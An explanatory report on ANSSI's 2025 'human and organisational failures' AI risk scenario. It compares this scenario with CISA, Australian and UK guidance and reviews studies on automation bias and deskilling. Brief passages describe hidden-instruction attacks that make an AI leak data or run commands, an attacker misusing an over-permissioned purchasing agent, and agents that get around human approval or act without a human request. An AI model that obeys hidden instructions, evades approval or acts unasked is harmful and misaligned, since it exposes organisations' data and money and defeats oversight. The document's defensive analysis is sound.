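# Human and organisational failures in AI adoption: the ANSSI 2025 cyber risk scenario

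## What ANSSI's scenario says

"Human and organisational failures" is a risk scenario in ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a joint analysis of the cyber risks of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In the scenario, untrained staff rely too much on AI and miss its errors, employees use AI tools that nobody approved, and over time an organisation loses the ability to work without the technology. ANSSI describes the scenario in one paragraph of four sentences and cites no evidence for it. The document's reference list includes guidance, attack taxonomies, standards and laws, but no studies of people working with automated systems.

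ANSSI, the Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information, is France's national authority for cybersecurity and cyber defence, created in 2009 under the Prime Minister's authority. It published the analysis on 7 February 2025, ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Five French public bodies worked on it: the data protection authority CNIL, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, the digital regulation centre PEReN and the defence ministry's AI agency AMIAD. According to ANSSI's press release *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), the agency also consulted public and private organisations with experience of AI. The analysis does not include what they reported.

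Nineteen agencies from 18 other countries co-signed the English version. Twelve of the countries are in the European Union, and the other six are the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, India, Singapore and South Korea. The Netherlands has two signatories, its cybersecurity centre and its intelligence service. No US agency signed, although the US cybersecurity agency CISA was a lead author of the 2023 guidelines on secure AI development on which the analysis builds.

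ANSSI lists five main risk scenarios:

- Attackers compromise the servers and administration tools on which an AI system runs, using ordinary vulnerabilities.
- Attackers go through a supplier, for instance by tampering with an open-source software library that AI developers use.
- Attackers move between connected systems, for instance by hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that it leaks data or runs commands elsewhere.
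- People and organisations fail in the ways described above.
- Attackers corrupt the data from which a model learns, so that it later gives wrong answers.

The human scenario is the only one without an attacker. ANSSI calls an attack on the hosting infrastructure plausible and critical, and notes that corrupting training data takes significant effort, but it does not indicate how likely staff are to over-rely on AI or use unapproved tools.

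### The paragraph, claim by claim

The paragraph begins with a lack of training, which ANSSI writes "can induce an over-reliance on automation" and leave people unable to notice when an AI system behaves abnormally. Over-reliance means accepting an automated system's outputs or actions without as much checking as its error rate calls for. Psychologists call the resulting errors automation bias. Accepting outputs unchecked may be sensible if a system errs once in a million cases, but not if it errs once in twenty.

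Over-reliance and the inability to notice anomalies are separate problems, although ANSSI attributes both to a lack of training. A clerk who stops reading an AI system's summaries is over-relying on it, while one who reads every summary may still lack the knowledge to recognise an invented figure. The opacity of AI systems is another plausible cause. Earlier in the same document, ANSSI describes many of them as "black boxes" whose decisions are difficult to explain, which makes it harder to find the source of an error. Trained staff face this opacity too, so it is unclear how much of the problem training could remove.

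Shadow AI is the use of mainstream generative AI tools without the approval or oversight of the organisation's IT department. In the scenario, ANSSI associates it with loss of confidential data, regulatory violations and damage to reputation. If an employee pastes a customer's contract into a public chatbot to get a summary, for example, the text sits on the provider's servers, outside the employer's control. If the contract contains personal data, the employer may also have broken data protection law, and the customer may take its business elsewhere. ANSSI's *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d’IA générative* (2024), a guide for organisations that deploy generative AI systems, adds that developers sometimes retrain models on users' requests, and that a model can reproduce material close to its training data. The guide rules out sending sensitive data to public tools such as ChatGPT,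 Gemini and the translation service DeepL.

This claim is about shadow AI, a narrower problem than weak governance. Governance means the rules, roles and checks by which an organisation decides which AI it uses, for what, and who answers for it. Shadow AI can spread even in a carefully governed organisation if the approved tool is poor and the public one is good. Approving an unsuitable system is bad governance but involves no shadow AI. ANSSI's definition also leaves it unclear whether some unapproved uses count as shadow AI. For example, an engineer might use open-source components to build an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out actions through other software, and connect it to the company's databases without telling anyone. Such an agent is hardly a "mainstream" tool, though the danger may be greater. ANSSI's analysis does not mention AI agents.

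ANSSI's third claim is that intensive and prolonged use of AI could lead to technological dependence, meaning that people can no longer take over when an AI system fails. The English text also calls this "lock-in", which is a little confusing because the word usually refers to the cost of leaving a supplier. A company that can change supplier quickly may still have nobody left who can do the work by hand. ANSSI discusses suppliers separately, in an appendix that advises organisations to check whether their contracts contain a reversibility clause (a right to get their data back and leave).

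ANSSI does not explain how the ability to take over disappears. Staff may lose a skill because they no longer use it, or the employer may abolish the posts. A process may also grow to a volume that no human team could handle, even if its members kept the skill. The cause matters because regular practice would preserve a skill but would not reduce the volume.

Finally, ANSSI considers the risk of dependence greater where AI systems serve critical activities, such as industrial environments, and especially where business processes are highly automated. Read grammatically, ANSSI's sentence does not make this claim about over-reliance or shadow AI. Industrial sites depend on operational technology (OT), the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment in places such as power stations and water works. An office whose AI assistant fails can often wait until the next day, but a water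 works cannot stop treating water while engineers look for the fault.

ANSSI words nearly all of this with "can" and "could". One documented case is enough to make such a claim literally true. In the paragraph, ANSSI does not state how often these failures occur, how severe they are, or whether training prevents them, all of which matter to an organisation deciding where to spend its money.

### Differences in the French text

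The French version, ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), uses the heading "Lacunes humaines et organisationnelles". "Lacunes" means gaps, such as missing training or rules, while the English "failures" suggests events or people who did something wrong. The French heading fits better because most of the paragraph beneath it describes conditions that exist before any incident.

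A more important difference is that the English version omits a link between shadow AI and loss of control. In the French version, shadow AI is liable to worsen "cette perte de maîtrise" (this loss of control), as well as to increase the risks of leaks, violations and bad publicity. The phrase refers to the preceding sentence, in which people rely too much on automation and fail to detect abnormal behaviour. The French version therefore describes a causal chain in which missing training weakens people's control over AI and unapproved tools weaken it further. This is plausible because an IT department that does not know a tool is in use cannot monitor its errors or train anyone to spot them. The English version introduces shadow AI with "in addition", as a separate item with its own list of harms. The foreign agencies signed the English version, so their signatures do not cover the link.

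The French and English versions also differ on dependence. The French has no equivalent of the English "lock-in". It says that human action could "probablement" ("probably") no longer replace these technologies in the event of a failure, a qualifier the English omits.

### A scenario without an attacker

By ANSSI's own definitions, the scenario is an odd fit for an analysis of cyber risk. ANSSI's undated note *Cybersécurité des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle* defines the cybersecurity of an AI system as the study of its vulnerabilities and their remedies, with the aim of guaranteeing confidentiality, integrity and availability against an attacker. It places wrong results and hallucinations (false content that a model generates) in a different field, safety, where no one acts with malicious intent. ANSSI will deal with a safety defect only if it could indirectly harm cybersecurity, and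 then only from that angle.

ANSSI's general risk method, *EBIOS Risk Manager* (2024), makes a similar distinction. Under this method, organisations use scenarios to study advanced risks from intentional acts, especially targeted or sophisticated attacks. They handle common risks, including accidents, by complying with a baseline of security rules. The February 2025 analysis does not claim to apply this method. If it did, untrained staff and unapproved chatbots would presumably fall under the baseline.

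The exception for indirect harm explains much of the puzzle. One of ANSSI's examples illustrates it. An AI system turns requests in ordinary language into rules for a firewall, the filter that controls which traffic may enter or leave a network. The model mistakenly writes an unsuitable or overly permissive rule, which goes directly into the organisation's firewall management system, and an attacker uses it to get in.

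There is no human reviewer in ANSSI's version. Adding one connects the example to the scenario:

1. An administrator asks for a rule that lets a maintenance contractor reach one server.
2. The AI system produces a rule that opens the server to every address on the internet.
3. A reviewer, who has seen the system write many correct rules, trusts this one and approves it after a glance.
4. Weeks later an attacker scanning for open servers finds this one and enters the network.

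Nobody has acted with hostile intent up to the third step, and ANSSI would class the episode as a safety failure. The fourth step makes it a security incident, although the attacker never touched the AI system. Over-reliance matters because the reviewer was the last person who could have stopped the faulty rule.

A leak through shadow AI has no such final step. When the employee submits the contract to the chatbot, the organisation has already lost control of confidential data. ANSSI's threat report *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026) accepts that employees can cause leaks unintentionally. An attacker may later break into the provider and make the harm worse, but the harm does not depend on an attack. On a strict reading of ANSSI's definition, the leak is therefore outside cybersecurity, but the agency reads its definition more loosely. In another example from the same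 note, an AI system misjudges the sensitivity of office documents, which then receive inadequate protection. ANSSI counts this as a potential breach of confidentiality without mentioning any attacker.

Dependence belongs more clearly in a cyber analysis because it affects how much damage an attack can do. ANSSI warned in its press release that the root cause of an AI system's unexpected behaviour is particularly hard to identify, which complicates the investigation of a suspected attack. The agency therefore wants organisations to prepare for a long outage, or for a period when they cannot quickly establish whether they can trust the AI component. An organisation can switch the system off during the investigation if its staff can still do the work themselves. Otherwise, it must either keep running a suspect system or stop the work.

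### The measures ANSSI recommends

The table matches recommendations from ANSSI's main guidelines and appendix checklist to the claims in the paragraph. ANSSI itself does not pair its recommendations with its scenarios.

| Claim | Recommended measures |
|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Set the system's autonomy according to risk, business needs and the criticality of its actions; add human validation where necessary; train staff and executives |
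| Missed anomalies | Monitor AI systems continuously; train staff and executives |
| Shadow AI | Adopt rules for the use of generative AI |
| Technological dependence | Provide a degraded mode without AI |
| Greater risk in critical activities | Limit the automation of critical actions; build safeguards into critical processes |

ANSSI addresses over-reliance most fully. Human validation means that a person approves an AI system's output or action before it takes effect, and ANSSI expects it to help with both cyber risks and unreliable outputs. Validation protects an organisation only if the reviewer can recognise a bad output and is willing to reject it. ANSSI does not discuss this difficulty, although its scenario begins by observing that untrained people may fail on both counts. In the firewall example above, validation took place but failed. ANSSI also does not say how to keep reviewers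 attentive, for instance by capping approvals per hour or planting deliberate errors among the correct outputs.

Much therefore depends on training, which ANSSI recommends for the whole organisation, including executives, so that those who decide on AI are well informed. The French text calls it "indispensable". The recommended training covers the challenges and risks of AI in general and, in the checklist, its security risks. Neither item includes practice in catching a particular system's mistakes, the ability the scenario describes as missing.

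In its 2025 checklist, ANSSI asks organisations only to "limit" the automation of critical actions by AI systems. Its 2024 guide was stricter, barring generative AI systems from carrying out critical actions automatically, such as deploying firewall rules. The 2025 wording may be softer because the checklist covers all AI systems that learn from data, including older and more predictable kinds.

ANSSI's checklist contains only a one-line remedy each for shadow AI and dependence. For shadow AI, ANSSI tells organisations to implement "framed generative AI usage policies", depending on how sensitive their work is. It doesn't advise them on how to find out which tools employees already use, or on offering an approved alternative. Employees who turned to a public chatbot because nothing else was available will therefore still lack an alternative once the policy takes effect.

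To address dependence, ANSSI recommends a degraded mode, a planned way of continuing operations without the AI system. The idea comes from its 2024 guide, which calls for at least a procedure that lets users bypass the system when it is unavailable or malfunctions. That is a sound precaution against an outage in the first year, but the scenario concerns dependence after long use, when the people who knew the manual procedure have forgotten it or left. By then, a degraded mode written at the design stage is of little use unless someone has rehearsed it, and neither document makes rehearsal part of this measure.

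### The crisis exercise of 11 February 2025

Four days after publishing the analysis, ANSSI ran a crisis exercise based on it. According to ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), more than 200 specialists in AI and cybersecurity worked through two attacks on the AI supply chain. In one, opportunistic criminals exploited a flaw in an open-source office assistant to steal data. In the other, a state-sponsored attacker poisoned the video surveillance system of a fictitious airport. The exercise did not include the scenario on human and organisational failures.

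ANSSI recorded eight problems from the discussions, including the loss of control over critical areas because of uncontrolled AI deployment. The recommendations include manual procedures that can replace AI in critical processes, and limits on automatic decisions. Participants also called for usage charters and for staff training that covers hallucinations and technological dependence, according to ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*, an annex to the report. They also observed that AI blurs the traditional boundary between safety and security, so a crisis team may first have to work out which kind of incident it is facing.

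This is some support for the scenario, but it is expert opinion rather than evidence of how often such failures occur. The support is even weaker on dependence, because the organisers raised the subject themselves. In one of their eleven guiding questions, they asked how organisations should balance the use of AI in security tools against risks that included dependence on automated systems.

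## How other cyber agencies treat the same risks

Other cybersecurity agencies have published advice on most of the risks in ANSSI's scenario. It records what specialists in government, and often in industry, agree is sensible practice. Most of the advice is voluntary, and it seldom cites evidence for claims about how people behave. It indicates which risks experts take seriously, but not how common those risks are or whether the remedies work.

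Three documents bear closely on the scenario:

- CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is for operators of critical infrastructure. The US agency wrote it with Australia's cybersecurity centre and seven other agencies, including Germany's BSI.
- ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* deals with AI agents built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. ASD's ACSC is the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which published the guidance in May 2026 with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.
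- DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers AI systems in general. DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, published it a week before ANSSI's analysis. The Code is voluntary, although it uses "shall" for its requirements and "should" for its recommendations.

In April 2025 the European standards body ETSI (2025) issued a technical specification based on the British Code, with 13 core principles that expand into 72 more detailed ones. In December it published a full European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). According to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the trade association techUK, the standard builds on the Code and on the 2023 guidelines that ANSSI also used.

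This advice probably draws on some practical experience. CISA lists BP, Cisco and four other companies as contributors, along with Australian infrastructure organisations, but it cites no study for its claims about over-reliance and lost skills. DSIT reports that between 83% and 90% of respondents to a consultation supported each principle in its Code, but that support doesn't show that the principles work.

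| Point | CISA (industrial sites) | ASD's ACSC (AI agents) | DSIT (AI systems generally) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Specific: how to check AI output, and what to do if it is wrong | One line on AI literacy | Firm requirement, but about security threats |
| Over-reliance | Describes the problem; suggests several checks | Detailed rules on human approval; no account of over-reliance | General provisions on human oversight |
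| Shadow AI | Nothing direct; some useful technical controls | Nothing direct; a register of permitted agents | Nothing direct; an inventory of assets |
| Technological dependence | Specific: skill loss, thresholds, fallback systems | Rollback and partial operation of the agent | Tested recovery plans |
| Accountability | Roles for leaders, engineers and security teams | Specific: ownership of risk, separate identities for agents, logs | Names the parties responsible under each principle |

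### Training

DSIT has the firmest wording. Under its Code, organisations "shall" include AI security in their training programmes, review the content regularly and tailor it to each person's role. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, a companion guide commissioned by DSIT, explains that "regularly" can mean from continuously, where the risk is high, to once a year. The required content concerns threats and vulnerabilities, so like ANSSI's training it leaves out practice in catching a system's mistakes. ASD's ACSC simply tells organisations to build AI literacy.

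CISA comes closest to teaching the ability that ANSSI describes as missing. It distinguishes manual skills that staff have lost from skills they never acquired, such as interpreting an AI system's output or repairing the system. It recommends training OT teams to check outputs against other evidence, including vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. For example, if an AI system reports that a pump is in good condition, an engineer can go and listen to it. CISA also recommends teaching teams what to do when an output is invalid.

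This check works only if the second source is independent. If the AI system drew its conclusion from a faulty vibration sensor, an engineer who consults the same sensor will wrongly confirm it. Office work also has fewer quick checks. To verify a summary of a contract, someone has to read the contract, which takes the time that the summary was supposed to save.

### Over-reliance and human approval

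CISA warns that operators who rely too much on AI may miss critical safety information if the AI system misses it. These omissions are harder to catch than wrong answers because they leave the operator no output to check. Training people to question AI outputs therefore helps little unless they also keep checking the equipment itself.

CISA also discusses false alarms, which ANSSI's paragraph does not mention. They distract operators, add to their mental load and can lead to further mistakes. CISA therefore wants operators to know how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real faults. Suppose an AI system checks a generator 1,000 times and a real fault is present once. If the system catches the fault but also raises an alarm in 1% of the healthy cases, it will produce about ten false alarms and one real one. Operators may then start to ignore its alarms and miss a real fault,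 which can also happen when they rely on the system too much.

The usual remedy for errors is to keep a person in charge of important decisions. CISA suggests putting an AI system's recommendations through a site's existing procedure for approving technical changes. It urges more caution with systems that control equipment directly, since a problem can escalate before anyone notices. For these, it recommends requiring a person to intervene at certain points, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold.

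ASD's ACSC gives the most detailed rules on human approval. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need it. A person should approve any action that has a high impact or is hard to reverse before the agent takes it, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. When an agent is uncertain, it should stop and refer the matter to a person. ACSC also recommends ranking actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, so that the safeguards fit the risk.

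The agency does not discuss reviewer fatigue. It comes closest when it warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that their logs may be too long and repetitive to be of much use. Ranking actions by risk could keep the number of approvals manageable, but the agency does not propose it for that purpose. The reviewer in the firewall example did not notice a bad request. The agency asks organisations to test whether an agent can get around human approval, but not whether a reviewer would notice such a request.

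Better explanations of AI outputs might help the people who review them. DSIT recommends that developers make outputs easy for people to assess, and CISA suggests that operators ask for clear documentation of how an AI system reached its output. CISA concedes that it is an open question whether current explanation techniques are good enough for industrial sites. Where organisations rely on human oversight to reduce a risk, DSIT requires them to verify the technical measures that support that oversight. Of all these agencies' guidance, this requirement comes closest to asking for proof that oversight works.

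### Shadow AI

None of the three documents deals with shadow AI as such. They are mostly written for organisations that have decided to adopt an AI system and now want to secure it, but employees can open a public chatbot in a browser without any such decision.

Some of the technical controls would still help. CISA advises against sharing sensitive data with externally hosted models. It also recommends recording connections to AI services, tracking which devices and users send data out, and inspecting prompts for material that should not leave the organisation. An IT department that did all this across its network would soon discover which chatbots employees use. These controls would complement the usage policy that ANSSI recommends, although they do not cover an employee who photographs a document with a private phone.

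ASD's ACSC recommends keeping a register of trusted agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent not on it. This would help against the engineer who quietly connects a home-made agent to company databases, but it protects only databases that check the register. An agent that uses the engineer's own password may also be mistaken for the engineer.

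AI can also enter an organisation without any employee choosing it. CISA says some industrial devices now have built-in AI and may need an internet connection to function. CISA tells buyers to demand details of these features from suppliers, including where the models run, and to insist on being able to switch the features off. ANSSI's definition of shadow AI would not cover a feature built into an approved machine.

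### Technological dependence

CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need during an outage, a cause of dependence that ANSSI does not name. It advises organisations to ask, before adopting AI, whether an established technology would meet their needs. If they go ahead, CISA recommends training to maintain people's operating skills while the AI system is in use, and written procedures for normal work, interventions and incidents.

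CISA also recommends thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. The agency gives no worked example, but at a water works the arrangement might look like this:

1. An AI system adjusts the speed of the pumps, while the older rule-based controller stays installed and ready.
2. Engineers set limits for water pressure and for the gap between the AI system's forecasts and the measured values.
3. When a reading crosses a limit, control returns to the older controller or to an operator.
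4. Engineers look for the fault while the water keeps flowing.

Falling back on the older controller is more robust than relying on a manual procedure that nobody practises, because staff can forget how to run the pumps and no human team could handle the same volume of work. But the site has to maintain two systems and keep people who understand both, which reduces the savings from AI. The thresholds also detect only the failures that someone thought to measure.

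CISA's advice on manual operation is less detailed. It does not suggest how often staff should practise, and ANSSI's advice on degraded mode has the same gap. CISA expects human oversight to help by keeping people trained for emergencies. That seems optimistic, because an operator who approves pump settings every day practises judging settings but not running the pumps by hand.

The other two agencies focus mainly on getting the AI system working again. DSIT requires organisations to create, test and maintain a recovery plan. The testing requirement improves on ANSSI's advice, but a plan to restore an AI system does not cover how staff would work without it. ASD's ACSC recommends ways to return an agent to an earlier, reliable state and to keep it partly functioning when some of its features fail. It does not discuss whether staff can still do the agent's job, but it does advise organisations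 to consider eliminating low-value tasks before automating them, which would leave fewer tasks dependent on AI.

### Accountability and binding law

ANSSI's paragraph does not address who is responsible for an AI system's mistakes. ASD's ACSC treats unclear responsibility as a separate risk, because several agents may share a task. For example, one agent may plan a payment, another look up the supplier and a third send the money to the wrong account. If the logs are incomplete, it can be impossible to establish where the error arose. The agency tells organisations to decide in advance who owns the risk and who is legally accountable, and to give every agent its own identity.

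CISA likewise wants logs to distinguish the AI system from human users and ordinary machines. Otherwise an investigator might attribute an AI system's action to the employee whose account it used. CISA places ultimate responsibility for physical safety with people, and asks for commitment from senior leaders, including the chief executive. DSIT assigns its principles to developers, those who control the data, and "system operators", which include organisations that only deploy another company's AI. An organisation that buys a finished product therefore still has its own duties under the Code.

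The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding. Once its duties for high-risk systems take effect, Article 14 will require providers to design those systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to notice anomalies, disregard or override an output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 will require organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of water and electricity, but usually not an assistant that only summarises office documents. The original 2024 text of Article 4 applied more widely, requiring providers and users of AI systems in general to take measures to ensure sufficient AI literacy among their staff. An amendment to the Act has been in force since July 2026, so employers can no longer rely on the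 2024 wording alone to determine their duties.

### How much autonomy to allow

The agencies differ most clearly on what AI systems may do on their own. ASD's ACSC, the strictest, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It recommends starting with limited permissions and extending them in stages as users learn what the agent can and cannot do.

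One of the agency's hypothetical scenarios shows why access matters. An organisation lets an agent handle purchasing and, to avoid friction, gives it wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. Nobody reviews the permissions after launch, and other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions. The attack succeeds because of earlier organisational failures of the kind that concern ANSSI.

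There is some tension in this advice, since organisations that kept agents to low-risk tasks would hardly need rules on approving high-impact actions. The agencies presumably expect many organisations to go further than advised. They note in their introduction that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

CISA says LLMs "almost certainly should not" make decisions about the physical safety of people and property at industrial sites, because they can invent plausible but false information. The warning does not extend to every kind of AI. Some industrial controllers already run small predictive models that balance loads or keep a process in a safe state. CISA still wants a person involved wherever AI actively controls equipment, and it prefers designs in which the industrial network sends data to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the network.

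Under DSIT's Code, an AI system may have any permissions on other systems that its function requires, regardless of the task, provided that the organisation has assessed the risk. ANSSI's 2025 analysis similarly leaves the degree of autonomy to each organisation's judgement of risk. A bank that wanted an agent to issue refunds could go ahead under the British Code with narrow permissions and a risk assessment, but ASD's ACSC would probably regard the task as too sensitive.

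Much of this advice postdates ANSSI's analysis, which does not mention agents. ANSSI's *Sécuriser un système IA agentique*, published on 30 October 2026, covers them in a series of short guides aimed mainly at cybersecurity professionals. *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that CISA, the NSA and the US standards institute NIST listed practices for incidents in which an agent acts without a human request during training or evaluation. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and seem more relevant to organisations that build or test agents than to those that only use them.

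### What the agreement is worth

Despite these differences, the agencies agree that people need training, that a person should control the most consequential actions, and that organisations must prepare for an AI system to fail. This agreement would count for more if the agencies had reached it independently, but the documents come largely from the same institutions. All six agencies behind the guidance on agents had also worked on the OT principles. The cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom signed ANSSI's analysis and co-authored the OT principles ten months later. The British agency also worked closely with the ministry on the Code, according to a press release from DSIT (2025).

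ANSSI's paragraph is broader than the others because it names shadow AI and its warning about dependence applies to any organisation, while CISA considers only industrial sites. An insurer that stops training claims handlers because an AI system drafts every decision has the problem ANSSI describes, but will find little help in CISA's advice about sensors and controllers. However, ANSSI's four sentences leave out details that the other agencies provide. CISA explains how skills are lost and gives specific ways to fall back on other systems, and ASD's ACSC explains how responsibility can disappear among several agents.

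## What studies of people working with AI found

ANSSI claims that untrained people rely too much on AI and miss its errors, and that long use of AI leaves them unable to take over from it. Researchers can test both of these causal claims. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis. Studies of programmers and security staff are closer to the scenario, but several record opinions or habits rather than missed errors.

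### Following wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six fictional cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who received error-free recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

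Reading a wrong recommendation probably had a larger effect than the scores show. The scores include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice, and only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. However, the trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

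The effect plausibly carries over to security work, since these were professionals who followed wrong advice they could have ignored, but its size may differ. The doctors had many chances to become suspicious because the advice was wrong in half of the cases, while an administrator who sees one bad firewall rule in fifty would have far fewer.

People also reject correct AI advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system gave correct advice in 75% of trials. Participants followed wrong advice in about 15% of all trials and rejected correct advice in about 21%. This means they rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart. They would have done better by accepting all the advice. More detailed advice with explanations improved their results a little, but only because they followed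 the AI system more often. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 on similar findings from medicine, where adding a person to check the AI's work made the results worse when AI alone outperformed people.

This complicates ANSSI's claim. A reviewer who rejects more outputs is not necessarily better, and an organisation that counts only the errors its staff let through will miss the good outputs they reject.

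### Programmers and security analysts

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of how AI assistants affect developers' attention to security, cites an earlier experiment in which developers with an assistant wrote less secure code than those without one but were more likely to believe it was secure. This misplaced confidence is close to the over-reliance that ANSSI describes, because people who feel confident have little reason to check. The 2026 study found that developers now tend to consider security when they review code rather than while they write it, so review has to catch more than it used to.

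Telling reviewers that AI helped write the code may not make them stricter. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), participants each judged four pieces of code, two of which came with a note that the author had used AI. The note did not bias their judgements, but the author's seniority did.

In a randomised trial at Meta in late 2024, an AI tool turned reviewers' comments into suggested code changes. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviewers who saw these suggestions took longer over their reviews. Engineers explained that they felt obliged to check the AI's code as well as the author's, so these reviewers were not over-relying on the tool. But Meta treated the extra time as a problem, and solved it by showing the suggestions to the code's authors and collapsing them for reviewers.

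Security operations centres, where analysts monitor networks for signs of attack, would be an ideal place to test the scenario. So far the evidence from them is thin:

- For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), researchers interviewed 25 practitioners. As these practitioners hand more work to LLMs, they worry less about false alarms and more about attacks that they miss through over-reliance. The interviews don't show how often this happens.
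- *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a study of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one organisation put to GPT-4 over ten months. They mostly wanted help with understanding a situation, such as what a command does, and did not hand over high-stakes decisions. The study did not measure the accuracy of their work.
- The same survey describes a Microsoft trial with 149 novices, who worked about 26% faster and 7% more accurately with the company's security assistant. Microsoft was testing its own product, and the trial was not blinded.
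- *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) cites a test in which expert reviewers accepted deliberately deceptive threat reports as often as authentic ones. The sample was only ten.

### Whether training prevents over-reliance

Every doctor in the Pakistani trial had taken the AI course, so the trial cannot show how much the course helped. But the doctors were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation, and few employers are likely to offer staff more training than that.

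Results from education conflict. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson on AI improved how students managed their use of an LLM in a science task. But it cites a 2025 preprint that, according to its title, found that a short course did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to an AI system's answers on 400 people, who solved logic problems and estimated quantities from pictures. One group saw a permanent disclaimer, another saw uncertain words highlighted, and a third received advice that implied the answer without stating it. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), each change reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the test, but participants generally did not get better at deciding when to rely on the AI system. Some grew more confident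 after deciding badly.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of whether security training changes behaviour at work. Over eight months, UC San Diego Health sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees. Four groups saw training material if they clicked on the link, while a control group saw only an error page.

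Trained employees fell for phishing emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. Under 2% of the control group fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 31% fell for one about vacation policy. Employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long ago.

One reason is that most employees paid little attention. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later, but Ho and colleagues caution that this may be because careful people are more likely to finish.

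Recognising a fraudulent email is a different skill from recognising a wrong AI output, and someone reviewing AI output at least knows that checking is part of the job. Even so, the trial gives reason to doubt the value of general courses on risk, which is roughly what ANSSI recommends. The result for interactive training is more encouraging and suggests that practice with realistic errors might help, although the trial does not show how much of the benefit came from the training.

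### Whether using AI weakens the skill to take over

The study most often cited as evidence of skill loss concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas and used it in some examinations but not others. According to the summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI in the three months afterwards.

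The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a drop of six points within three months would be striking. But the researchers compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors or patients to them. Zhou notes that the patients differed between the periods and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, adds that seasonal variation could explain some of the change.

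Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in a published reply, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the task. They consider this harmless unless hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that staff need when AI is absent or misleading. ANSSI's scenario describes that exception, so the reply disputes how alarming the finding is more than its relevance to an outage. Budzyń and colleagues themselves described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for better trials.

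Two later studies found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
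|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results after AI was removed differed significantly from its results before AI was introduced. The inexperienced doctors benefited from AI while they had it, but did not keep a significant benefit afterwards. Some of them performed only a few examinations in the last phase, and they had many months to improve through ordinary practice, which could hide a loss of skill.

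Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors may have suffered a temporary effect. The Polish study tested them while they were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian study tested doctors after AI had been removed. A temporary effect would still be a problem for an organisation facing an outage, because its staff would lose the AI system suddenly, while they were in the habit of using it, and would need their skills that same day.

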